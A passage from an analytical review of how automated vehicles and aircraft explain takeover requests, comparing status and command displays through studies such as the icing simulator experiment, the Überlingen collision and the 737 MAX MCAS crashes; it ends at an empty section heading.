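### Feeling informed and being informed

The most direct test of whether more detail makes people more aware found almost no benefit. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks. The takeover request came 11 seconds before the end. Eight groups received different versions of the request, four of them with spoken messages, and a ninth received no request.

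Participants then answered four questions, about the number of people at the roadworks, the speed limit there, the colour of the vehicle ahead and whether their car had overtaken a truck. Each version had 25 viewers, and their average scores out of four were as follows:

| Request | Pictures and a warning sound | Same, with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Reason added (roadworks) | 1.16 | 1.20 |
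| Distance, speed limit and nearby vehicles shown | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Same, with important objects highlighted | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No request | 1.72 | – |

Naming the reason for the takeover hardly changed the score. People with more detailed displays scored higher, but mainly because those displays showed the speed limit, which was the answer to one of the questions. Only 8% of people who saw the reason without speech knew the limit, compared with 64% of those whose display included it. Without that question, both groups averaged 1.08 out of three. The extra detail apparently taught people nothing about the road beyond what was on the display.

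Highlighting objects without speech made drivers feel more aware. On a standard questionnaire, they rated their situation awareness at 22.5 on average, compared with 16.0 for the group with no request. Yet both groups scored 1.72 on the questions.

The questionnaire's formula helps to explain the gap:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation seems to need, and supply is how much attention people feel they have to give. A display that makes a situation feel easier therefore raises the self-rated awareness score even if people learn nothing from it. The 2024 junction experiment used the same formula, so its higher scores are weak evidence that drivers understood the road better.

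Colley and colleagues conclude that a warning is enough, but their experiment can't establish that for real takeovers. Participants didn't have to drive, and the researchers had told them to watch the whole journey attentively, whereas a Level 3 driver might be looking up from a game. Asking participants whether the next lane was free would also have been more useful than asking the colour of the vehicle ahead, which a driver doesn't need to know to get through roadworks safely.

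### What each channel can carry

A message also has to suit the channel that carries it. Pictures and text are poor alerts because people looking at something else miss them. In one experiment in the review, Politis and colleagues had drivers play a game on a tablet and press a button when a request arrived. On average, drivers took 6.91 seconds to respond to a picture alone, 2.24 seconds to a sound and 2.85 seconds to a vibration. A purely visual request would use up almost all of a seven-second budget.

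Vibrations get attention quickly but can't convey much beyond a direction. Cohen-Lazry and colleagues vibrated one side of the seat to guide drivers into a lane. Their 27 drivers steered sooner and chose the correct direction more often than when the vibration gave no direction.

Speech can convey much more, but it takes time. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes spoken requests for people controlling drones. Each request had a beep, about 1.5 seconds of silence and then a message. It lasted three to four seconds in total when the message was a fragment and four to six seconds when it was a sentence. A driver who has to decide within three seconds wouldn't hear the end of most of these requests in time. Without the silence, the fragments would finish in time, after 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, but many of the sentences would still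 take longer than three seconds.

The longest spoken request in the roadworks video had 16 words, covering the takeover, the roadworks, the distance and the speed limit. At an ordinary speaking pace, it would take 6.4 of the 11 seconds. Long messages may also lead drivers to delay taking over. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few drivers waited for the warning sound to end before taking over, which led to a crash in the simulator.

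Pratticò and colleagues describe an experiment by Chai and colleagues in which drivers reacted more slowly to sped-up speech than to speech at normal speed. Abstract tones worked best as alerts. Drivers found speech easier to understand than the tones, but their takeovers were somewhat worse with it.

It therefore makes sense to begin with a tone or vibration and follow it with a few words. Forster and colleagues tested a similar combination with 17 drivers who were reading magazines. Adding a spoken explanation to a beep didn't change when the drivers first looked at the road, but they put their hands on the wheel sooner and were more satisfied with the request.

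An image on the windscreen lets drivers look towards the road while they take in the information, but having to interpret it can slow them down. When van den Beukel and colleagues added an icon of hands holding a steering wheel to a sound, their 37 drivers took 4.88 seconds to act instead of 4.32. The icon only repeated the sound's message, so the drivers gained nothing from the extra time they took to interpret it.

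### Why similar displays get different results

Across their 25 experiments, Kim and colleagues counted 17 cases in which a new interface made drivers react significantly faster, three in which it made them slower, and eight with no significant difference. (They give the total as 27, but these figures add up to 28.) All the experiments took place in simulators.

This count somewhat overstates the interfaces' success. When an experiment measured two reaction times and both fell, the reviewers counted an improvement even if only one drop was significant. Many of the improvements also came from adding a sound to a visual request or making an alert more urgent, which has little to do with explanations.

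In two of the three slower results, researchers had added text or an icon to a sound, which gave drivers something extra to read and may explain the delay. The third combined augmented reality with a vibration, which only the tractor experiment did. That experiment's analysis found no significant delay in the first steering movement, so this result may not count as slower.

A slower reaction isn't always worse. Colley and colleagues mention an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which the single word "Fog" slowed takeovers but made drivers more comfortable. Drivers may have spent the extra time building a better picture of the road, or just reading, and we can't tell which from reaction times alone.

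Small samples could account for many of the null results. Half of the experiments in the review had 27 drivers or fewer. Stanton and colleagues calculated that their 25 drivers gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-to-strong effect. If the true benefit were half that size, their chance of detecting it would fall to about 30%. If two laboratories then ran the same experiment, one would detect the benefit and the other would miss it about four times in ten.

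The time budget also matters. Roche and Brandenburg varied the urgency of the request for 52 drivers. More urgent requests led to faster takeovers when drivers had seven seconds but made no significant difference when they had three, perhaps because the situation itself already looked urgent. Drivers had twelve seconds in the tests of the carpet and the arrow, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain with seven.

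Repetition in studies probably makes displays seem more effective than they would be on the road. The tractor drivers received a request about every 110 seconds, and their needless braking became less frequent as they went on. They also knew that a slow vehicle would cause every request. A commuter might see the carpet display for the first time after months of uneventful driving, with no recent reminder of what it means.

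Perfect reliability has a similar effect. The researchers told the tractor drivers that the automation would work perfectly, and the displays were never wrong, so anyone who followed the carpet without checking the mirror got the benefit at no risk. The gains in the table are therefore close to the best case, though this doesn't explain why experiments disagree.

### When the sensors are part of the problem

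A display can show a free lane only if the car can detect one. Colley and colleagues argue that a car with all the relevant information might not need the driver. This objection applies to the tractor experiment, because a real car that could detect a tractor 12 seconds ahead and measure the gap in the next lane could probably have slowed down and followed the tractor without help.

The objection is weaker when a car can still sense its surroundings but can't go on driving, for example because it is nearing the end of the roads where it can drive itself. It could then reliably show the traffic in the next lane. If the car has lost its cameras, a carpet would be guesswork. Colley and colleagues suggest directing drivers' attention to important areas such as the mirrors instead, which requires much less certainty about what is there.

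How much an explanation helps may depend on what has gone wrong. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues studied takeovers during attacks on a simulated car's driving system. In their preliminary results, explanations seemed to help more with some types of attack than with others.

The problem is most acute in fog, which can obscure the view of both the driver and the cameras. Dou and colleagues tested 48 drivers in clear air, light fog and dense fog, giving them a cue about the hazard, a cue about the action to take, or no cue. The hazard cues improved drivers' awareness of the situation. The action cues led to better takeovers when visibility was poor, though the researchers warn that these cues could make drivers complacent. A simulator can always compute the right action in fog because it has a complete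 record of where every vehicle is. On a real road, fog may make a car less able to work out the right action when the driver most needs that advice.

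## Is it better to state the problem or to give an instruction?

The carpet in the tractor experiment was a status display, which describes the situation and leaves the person to decide what to do. The arrow was a command display, which specifies the action. Drivers did about equally well with both, but the experiment didn't test what happens when either display is wrong.

An instruction saves a person the time needed to choose an action. But if the machine is wrong, anyone who follows the instruction without checking makes the same mistake, and checking uses up the time the instruction was meant to save. A status display leaves the person to work out what to do, which is more work, but in doing so they may notice that something doesn't fit. The best-known test of this trade-off studied pilots dealing with ice, using an aid that was often wrong.

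### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that keeps the nose level. Either can stall, which means that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it stops working. The remedies are nearly opposite. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tail stall the pilot raises the nose and retracts the flaps. The wrong remedy makes the stall worse.

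Pilots often have little information about ice on their aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing an ice-detection system, surveyed airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 respondents said they relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the wings either.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had a status display showing where ice was on the aircraft, another had a command display showing how to respond, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced-up aircraft. The wings were iced in eight approaches, the tailplane in eight, and neither in four. Each display was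 correct 70% of the time.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was correct, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and in types of icing that pilots didn't know well.

The status display therefore gave only partial protection. A pilot who believes a false report of ice on the tail will sensibly choose the remedy for a tail stall. But that pilot can still catch the error by feel, because ice on the wing tends to shake the whole airframe, while ice on the tail tends to shake the control column. A pilot who is thinking about where the ice is may notice the mismatch, whereas one following an instruction to pull back has less reason to think about it. Pilots who don't know how a type of icing feels can't make that comparison, which may be why errors did more harm in unfamiliar conditions.

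Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues reported on the same experiment and were more favourable to commands. They suggested that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. A status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

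The experiment is too small to establish at what point one kind of display becomes better than the other. Its aid was also wrong far more often than a regulator would allow in a real cockpit. A more reliable aid would mislead pilots less often, but they might check it less, so each error could do more damage.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990, in an air-defence task where people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

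A 2014 meta-analysis combined these two experiments with 16 others. It ranked the aids in each experiment by how much of the work they did for the person, then used Kendall's tau to measure whether performance rose or fell with that rank. Tau runs from −1 (performance always fell as the aid did more) to 1 (performance always rose).

| | All experiments with data | Experiments comparing help with assessment and help with choosing an action |
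|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Performance after the aid failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More help from an aid led to better results in routine operation but worse results after a failure. This pattern was strongest when aids went from describing the situation (a status display) to selecting an action (a command display).

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments that crossed that line supplied data on performance after a failure, and the icing experiment was not one of them. "Failure" here also meant that the aid stopped working completely and people had to do the task by hand. That tests whether they had kept up their skills and their awareness of the situation, rather than whether they would follow bad advice.

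The ranking method is also weak because it records whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, so a small drop counts as much as a large one. Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked at the results from complex work settings, question whether the method can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness. Most of the 18 experiments tested students.

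Later work has not repeated the icing comparison directly. Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the stage at which automation helped people control a simulated robotic arm, in routine runs and when something went wrong. In the meta-analysis, which used an early version of their data, aids that did more helped more in routine work but also reduced awareness more. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* describes a test in which 29 pilots flew approaches with a simulated icing failure. Pilots whose displays showed how close the aircraft was to its limits had fewer upsets than those with standard displays. This supports giving pilots information about ice, but the test compared some help with none.

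An older cockpit simulation may help explain why instructions weaken awareness. Pilots who used interactive on-screen procedures finished sooner and made fewer errors than those with paper checklists, but they tended to react to the procedures without fully understanding the problem or the consequences of their actions.

### How reliable does an instruction have to be?

Suppose a supervisor receives an instruction and can either follow it at once or ignore it and work out the answer. Following it gives the right action in a share *p* of cases. Working out the answer takes longer, so only a share *t* of these checks finish in time. Of the checks that finish, a share *a* lead to the right action. If running out of time always means failure, following the instruction blindly is better when

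p > t × a

If 95% of finished checks lead to the right action, the break-even points are:

| Checks that finish in time | Instruction must be right more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% of the time |
| 80% | 76% of the time |
| 95% | 90% of the time |
| 100% | 95% of the time |

Following an instruction that is right only half the time can still work better than checking carefully if the check usually finishes too late. Following one that is right 70% of the time, like the information in the icing experiment, works better only if fewer than about 74% of checks finish in time.

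The share of people who finish depends on the display as well as on how much time they have. In Coury (1992), 20 people learned to identify the state of a system from either a set of digits or a polygon. They then had to do it in 100%, 50% and 25% of the average time they had taken in training. How well they did depended on the type of display and on how uncertain the system's state was. A display that people can read faster raises *t*, which raises the standard an instruction has to meet.

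The formula treats a wrong action and a late one as equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrong action is four times as bad, and that 80% of checks finish in time. Out of 100 cases, someone who checks takes the wrong action in 4 and runs out of time in 20, for a total of 36 penalty points. Someone who follows the instruction gets 4 points each time it is wrong, and so reaches 36 points if it is wrong in 9 cases. The instruction must therefore be right 91% of the time to match checking, up from 76%. This fits the advice to use a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful.

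Checking looks much better if a supervisor who runs out of time can still follow the instruction. It is then better than obeying without checking whenever finished checks are more accurate than the instruction, no matter how many checks are cut short. But this holds only if following the instruction late still works. A driver who starts to swerve three seconds late, for example, may hit the obstacle anyway.

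The comparison also assumes that the checker has independent evidence. A status display relies on the same sensors as a command display, so a bad reading corrupts both. Suppose each display is right 70% of the time. With a correct status display, pilots choose the right action in 98% of cases, and with a wrong one they notice the error and choose correctly in half. If they always have time to decide, they succeed in 84% of cases, compared with 70% if they obey a command display. If they run out of time in a fifth of cases, their success rate with the status display drops to 67%, slightly below that of the command display.

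A supervisor rarely knows *p* for the case at hand. Bragg and colleagues proposed a cockpit display that included a continuously updated indication of how reliable the ice-detection system was. Pilots could then follow the advice when it was probably right and check it only when it was doubtful.

### A command that pilots are trained to obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners is a command display that works well in practice. It uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to work out whether one is on a collision course. It first gives a traffic advisory, the spoken words "traffic, traffic", so that pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend" with no reason given. Its designers assume that pilots will begin to respond to the first such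 command within about five seconds.

In the formula's terms, a pilot's own check would be slow and not very accurate. Two airliners approach each other at several hundred metres per second, and a pilot can't easily judge by eye, especially at night, whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. Obeying a needless command usually does little harm, since an aircraft that climbs a few hundred feet can come back down.

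TCAS can also coordinate the two aircraft's maneuvers, which a pilot can't do alone. When both aircraft have the system, the units communicate by radio so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend. A pilot who improvises may undo that coordination.

That happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots, and everyone on both aircraft died. The controller had noticed too late that both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and on crossing paths. The table combines the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, with an account by the aviation journalist David Learmount.

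| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller orders a descent |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot starts to comply within about two seconds | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew keeps descending |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent | |
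| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. In the cockpit transcript attached to the BFU report, one pilot remarks, "It says climb," and another replies, "He is guiding us down." They had about half a minute to resolve it. The controller had given crossing traffic as the reason for his command, while TCAS had given no reason. The controller's repeated order may have persuaded them to descend, although he didn't know what commands TCAS had given either crew.

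Either source of commands would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it at the time of the actual collision. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different sources and both descended. Checking whether "descend" was a reasonable command could not have revealed the conflict, because the command was reasonable until the other aircraft also started to descend.

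A short explanation, such as "other aircraft descending", might have shown the Tupolev's crew why they had to climb. It would also have taken longer to say and given them more to discuss. Aviation rules instead specify beforehand which command takes priority.

The rules at the time didn't do this clearly, and the BFU lists incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS regulations and instructions among the causes. After the report came out, FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported the position of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that TCAS commands take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Procedures from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger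 the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller then stops giving that aircraft instructions to change its path until the conflict is over.

Few other systems meet these conditions. For example, a car system that instructs the driver to move left usually hasn't coordinated with the car in the left lane to make room.

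### Several true alerts and a hidden cause

Describing the problem can also fail if the crew gets several descriptions and none names the cause. This contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading. The captain's control column started to shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall. The crew also received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, for nine or ten seconds to lower the nose. If the pilots corrected this with the switches on the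 control wheel, MCAS started again five seconds later.

The remedy was a standard procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which includes cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and follow this procedure. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly and didn't simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots in the test therefore felt the nose go down without the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the crews on the real flights also had to explain.

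Three crews met the fault in the air, and each responded differently:

| Flight | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Corrected several nose-down movements, then used the cut-out switches; worked through three checklists and landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Corrected more than 20 movements over six minutes, but not the last few fully; crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Discussed the cut-out switches after the second movement and apparently used them, but the nose stayed heavy; the switches were apparently back on shortly before the crash |

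The captain of the first flight confirmed the cause by switching the motor off and then on again. The problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off for good. The crew of Lion Air 610 had minutes to find the same answer and did not, so extra time alone doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. Misdiagnosis alone can't explain the Ethiopian crash, because that crew apparently did find the right switches. By then, the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

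The airspeed and altitude alerts were accurate, since the readings did disagree. But each pointed to its own checklist, and neither showed the crew that the same bad sensor was about to push the nose down. US certification rules already required alerts to help a crew identify the condition and decide what to do, including when several alerts come at once. But the NTSB pointed out that the regulator's guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond and gave no clear direction on how to allow for multiple alerts.

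The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. It said Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, considering all the alerts a crew might face, and change the displays, procedures or training where real pilots might not respond as assumed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the board also wanted most other passenger planes reassessed in a similar way, foreign regulators notified, and better methods developed for testing assumptions about pilots. Certification rules would then require those methods. The board also asked for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them by priority.

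Such a tool would fall between a status display and a command display, because it would name the most likely cause but leave the pilot to choose the response. It would need a way to recognise a bad sensor, or it could name the wrong cause with confidence. The two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on one of these flights and about 59 on the other, so the tool would have had evidence of a fault.

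### Suggesting an action or taking it

A machine can also carry out an action itself instead of giving an instruction. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared this with suggestions that pilots could refuse. The US Army researchers tested 24 Army aviators on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: watching warning lights, tuning a radio, tracking a target and managing fuel. When the estimated workload became too high, the system either turned a switch red to suggest automating a task or automated it without the pilot's approval. It handed tasks back in the same two ways. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered the suggestions and changes.

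| | Forced, no panel | Suggested, no panel | Forced, panel | Suggested, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio task (higher is better) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

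Pilots who could refuse did better on the radio task and understood the situation better, and having to decide didn't significantly raise their workload. The gain in understanding may be partly an artefact, because one question was about which tasks the system had recently automated, and that is easier to remember for someone who flipped the switches.

In Vogl and colleagues' study, multitasking and anticipation were both better on average with the panel, and self-rated workload was about the same. They still recommend hiding the panel by default, on the grounds that it increased workload and hurt multitasking and anticipation. The confusion may come from their analysis, which reversed the sign of the multitasking scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Understanding did get worse with the panel, mostly when the system switched tasks without asking.

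The experiment is stronger evidence for letting pilots refuse a handoff than for hiding the reasons for one. It is less relevant to emergencies, because ignoring a red switch only kept the pilot busy, while ignoring a TCAS command could lead to a fatal collision within half a minute.

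## Should the explanation come before, during or after the takeover?

A ten-second spoken explanation won't fit into a seven-second time budget, but it can come before or after the takeover. If the car can predict that it will reach its limit, it can warn the driver half a minute ahead. It can also give the reason afterwards, which is too late for that takeover but may help with the next one. There is some evidence for both approaches, but they are hard to rank because researchers have rarely compared the timings directly and have often measured how drivers felt instead of what they did.

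### Explaining afterwards

Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested late explanations on 45 drivers aged 22 to 28. Their simulated Level 3 car drove at 80 km/h. It could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog that cut visibility to less than 40 metres, and it requested a takeover ten seconds before reaching either limit. The researchers randomly assigned the drivers to three groups of 15:

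| Group | During the request | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Take over!" twice (2 seconds) | Nothing |
| Trigger cue | "Thick fog, take over!" or "Sharp curve, take over!" twice (4 seconds) | Nothing |
| Cue and reason | Same as the trigger cue group | A spoken reason (10 seconds) |

The explanation began five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on, usually about 40 seconds after the takeover. After a stretch of fog, for example, drivers heard that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less.

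Each driver went through 13 scenes, eight of which led to a takeover request. Most of the scenes combined fog with a curve, so drivers could easily blame the wrong one. In a fourteenth scene, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather, but a simulated fault prevented the request. The automation then switched off, and a driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. After the drive, participants took a test in which they were given descriptions of the first 13 scenes and had to say whether the car could handle each one.

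| | Bare request | Trigger cue | Cue and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score (out of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Crashed | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Before they started, all the drivers had read a manual that gave the car's limits, including the exact thresholds. This was evidently not enough, since the median driver with the bare request scored only 9, and someone who answered that the car could not handle any of the scenes would have scored 8.

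The trigger cue raised test scores but made little difference when no request came. Most of the drivers who had also heard the reasons took over in time. They don't seem to have become wary of the car in general, since at least half of them got every answer right, including those for the five scenes the car could handle. In signal detection theory, this looks like better sensitivity and not just a greater readiness to intervene. Counting needless takeovers during the drive would test this more directly, but the paper doesn't give a count.

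The groups were small. If the messages had no effect, crash counts as uneven as 7, 6 and 1 would still occur about 4% of the time. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the reason. If the reason had no effect, a split as uneven as six crashes to one would occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as five early takeovers to twelve about 2.5% of the time.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the threshold. Each message gave both, and road signs showed how tight each curve was. By the fourteenth scene, drivers in the third group had heard the 230-metre threshold four times. They could have compared it with a sign without knowing why curves cause trouble, so a message with only the threshold might have worked just as well.

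The experiment shows only that drivers can learn from an explanation that comes too late to help with the takeover it describes. It does not show that afterwards is the best time to explain, because no group heard the reason during the request and no group heard it without the cue.

Conditions were also favourable, because drivers had no other task and could watch the road and see the curve coming. A driver looking at a phone may miss the curve even if they know the car's limits well. The last scene also repeated the conditions of the tenth, a curve with a radius of 150 metres in clear weather. Matsuo and colleagues point out that drivers in earlier studies soon forgot what they had learned in training. That is a good argument for repeating the reason after every takeover, but a single session can't show how long drivers remember the lesson or when they would tire of hearing the reason.

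### Understanding the car without trusting it more

An earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues seems less encouraging. Forty drivers went through three takeovers each, and half heard an explanation 14 seconds after each request. The explanations didn't make drivers trust or accept the car more, and after a takeover at roadworks, trust fell among the drivers who had heard one. These drivers felt more strongly that they understood the system, but as Matsuo and colleagues note, the researchers did not check whether they actually did.

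The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Körber and colleagues measured attitudes, while Matsuo and colleagues measured knowledge of the car's limits and what drivers did when the car reached a limit without warning. A driver can learn where a car fails without trusting it more, and it would make sense to trust it less near those limits. The results from the roadworks video also suggest that the feeling of understanding is weak evidence of learning.

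The explanations also differed in content. Körber and colleagues explained what had caused a particular takeover and what followed from it, while Matsuo and colleagues added a rule that drivers could apply in other situations. Knowing that the car can't handle curves tighter than 230 metres helps a driver predict the next takeover request, whereas knowing that roadworks caused the last one may not.

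Fourteen seconds may also be too early. Drivers often need longer than that to feel fully in control, so some in Körber's experiment probably didn't feel that way yet when the explanation started. Waiting until the driver switches the automation back on avoids this problem.

### Half a minute's notice

Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, looked at information that arrives before the request. Twenty-three people played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards roadworks. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, a beep told them to take over. To make things harder, another vehicle was behaving dangerously, for example by swerving between lanes. Each person experienced four versions of the request, then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

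| 30 seconds before the roadworks | 15 seconds before | Average rank | Felt time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice that a request is coming | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

People clearly preferred the two versions with early notice. Adding an explanation to the notice did not significantly change the ranking, although 13 of the 23 people put the version with the explanation first. The explanation also roughly doubled the average time pressure people felt.

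The explanations were probably too long. One is 35 words long in English translation, which would take 14 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. If it started after the beep, it would still be playing when the car had almost reached the roadworks. One participant realised at the beep that it was time to take over, then forgot because the explanation was distracting. Eight people found even the early version too long or too detailed. A few words half a minute ahead might have worked better, but the researchers didn't try that.

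These are preferences, and the paper has no results on how well people took over, but Wiehr and colleagues cite two experiments that measured behaviour. In one, people who heard an early sound looked at the road more before the takeover and put their other task aside sooner. In the other, people who got early pictures and sounds about the right manoeuvre responded faster and had more time left before a possible collision.

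Like a longer time budget, half a minute's notice is possible only when the car can detect the problem in advance. The researchers suggest that cars could warn each other about erratic drivers, but this would work only if enough road users agreed to share the data.

Motorway exits are easier to foresee. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers had to take over before leaving a motorway. Some requests came all at once, while others came in three stages, with information first, then a warning, then a command. With the staged requests, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over sooner and needed less time to prepare. They also reported more trust and less workload.

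The staged requests helped most among women and among drivers who didn't respond until the command. The late responders may have used the earlier stages to get ready, even though they hadn't yet touched the controls. But a staged request gives drivers both more notice and more information, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the information.

Interruptions can also reduce the benefit of early information. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, 45 people watched driving videos with either a generic cue or one specific to the coming task. On half of the trials, they had to make an unrelated decision about lanes after the cue and before the takeover. Specific cues led to better takeovers overall, but the interruption reduced the advantage. People coped better with interruptions as the session went on. A driver who hears about roadworks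 30 seconds ahead and then goes back to a game could easily lose track in the same way. Wiehr's participants were free to keep playing until the beep.

### Details on request

One of those participants suggested giving drivers more information only if they want it. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a test of this idea. One version of an in-car assistant stated what was happening and why at once, and another gave information on demand. Drivers using the on-demand version complied with fewer takeover requests when its information was 67% accurate than when it was always accurate. Accuracy made no difference to compliance among drivers using the version that gave everything at once.

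One interpretation is that being given a reason persuades people to comply even when the source is often wrong. Complying would be over-reliance if the takeover was unnecessary, but the right decision if the car did need help and only the stated reason was wrong. In that second case, the drivers who held back were making the more dangerous mistake. Compliance alone doesn't show which case applies.

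### Explaining a manoeuvre before the car makes it

The most direct comparison of explanations given before and after an action comes from an experiment in which nobody had to take over. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated car that could drive the whole trip by itself. On one drive, a voice explained each unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds before the car made it, with messages such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On another, the explanation came within a second after the manoeuvre. The third drive had no explanations, and on the fourth the car explained what it was about to do and then asked permission.

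People trusted the car more when the explanation came beforehand than when it came afterwards or not at all. Timing made no significant difference to anxiety or workload. When the researchers averaged the two timings, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Asking for permission didn't help either, and people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted.

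Du and colleagues argue that Körber's experiment found no gain in trust because of when the explanations came. That is plausible, but the explanations also differed in content. Körber's drivers heard why they had to take over, while Du's passengers heard what the car would do by itself. The events in Du's study also varied with the timing. For example, the car stopped for an approaching police vehicle in the "before" drive and changed lanes for a parked one in the "after" drive, so some of the gap in trust between drives may come from the events.

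*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) measured awareness as well as trust in a larger online experiment. The 340 participants watched videos of a car doing puzzling things, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian came into view. Before the car acted, one group learned what it had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"). A second group also learned what this meant (the pedestrian intended to cross), and a third group learned both of these and the likely outcome (a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian).

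All three kinds of explanation improved people's answers to questions about the scene, and none was significantly better than the others. Trust was highest with the middle version. As in the roadworks video, the awareness scores may partly reflect reading the explanation, because a viewer who has just seen the word "pedestrian" can easily name the road user in front of the car.

Avetisyan and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues that did measure driving. The car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle, and drivers heard beforehand what it was doing, why, or both. Those who heard both drove most safely but had the highest workload. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, apparently because they tried to take back control without understanding why it was braking. An early message can therefore do harm if it prompts people to act but leaves out the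 reason.

### When no request comes

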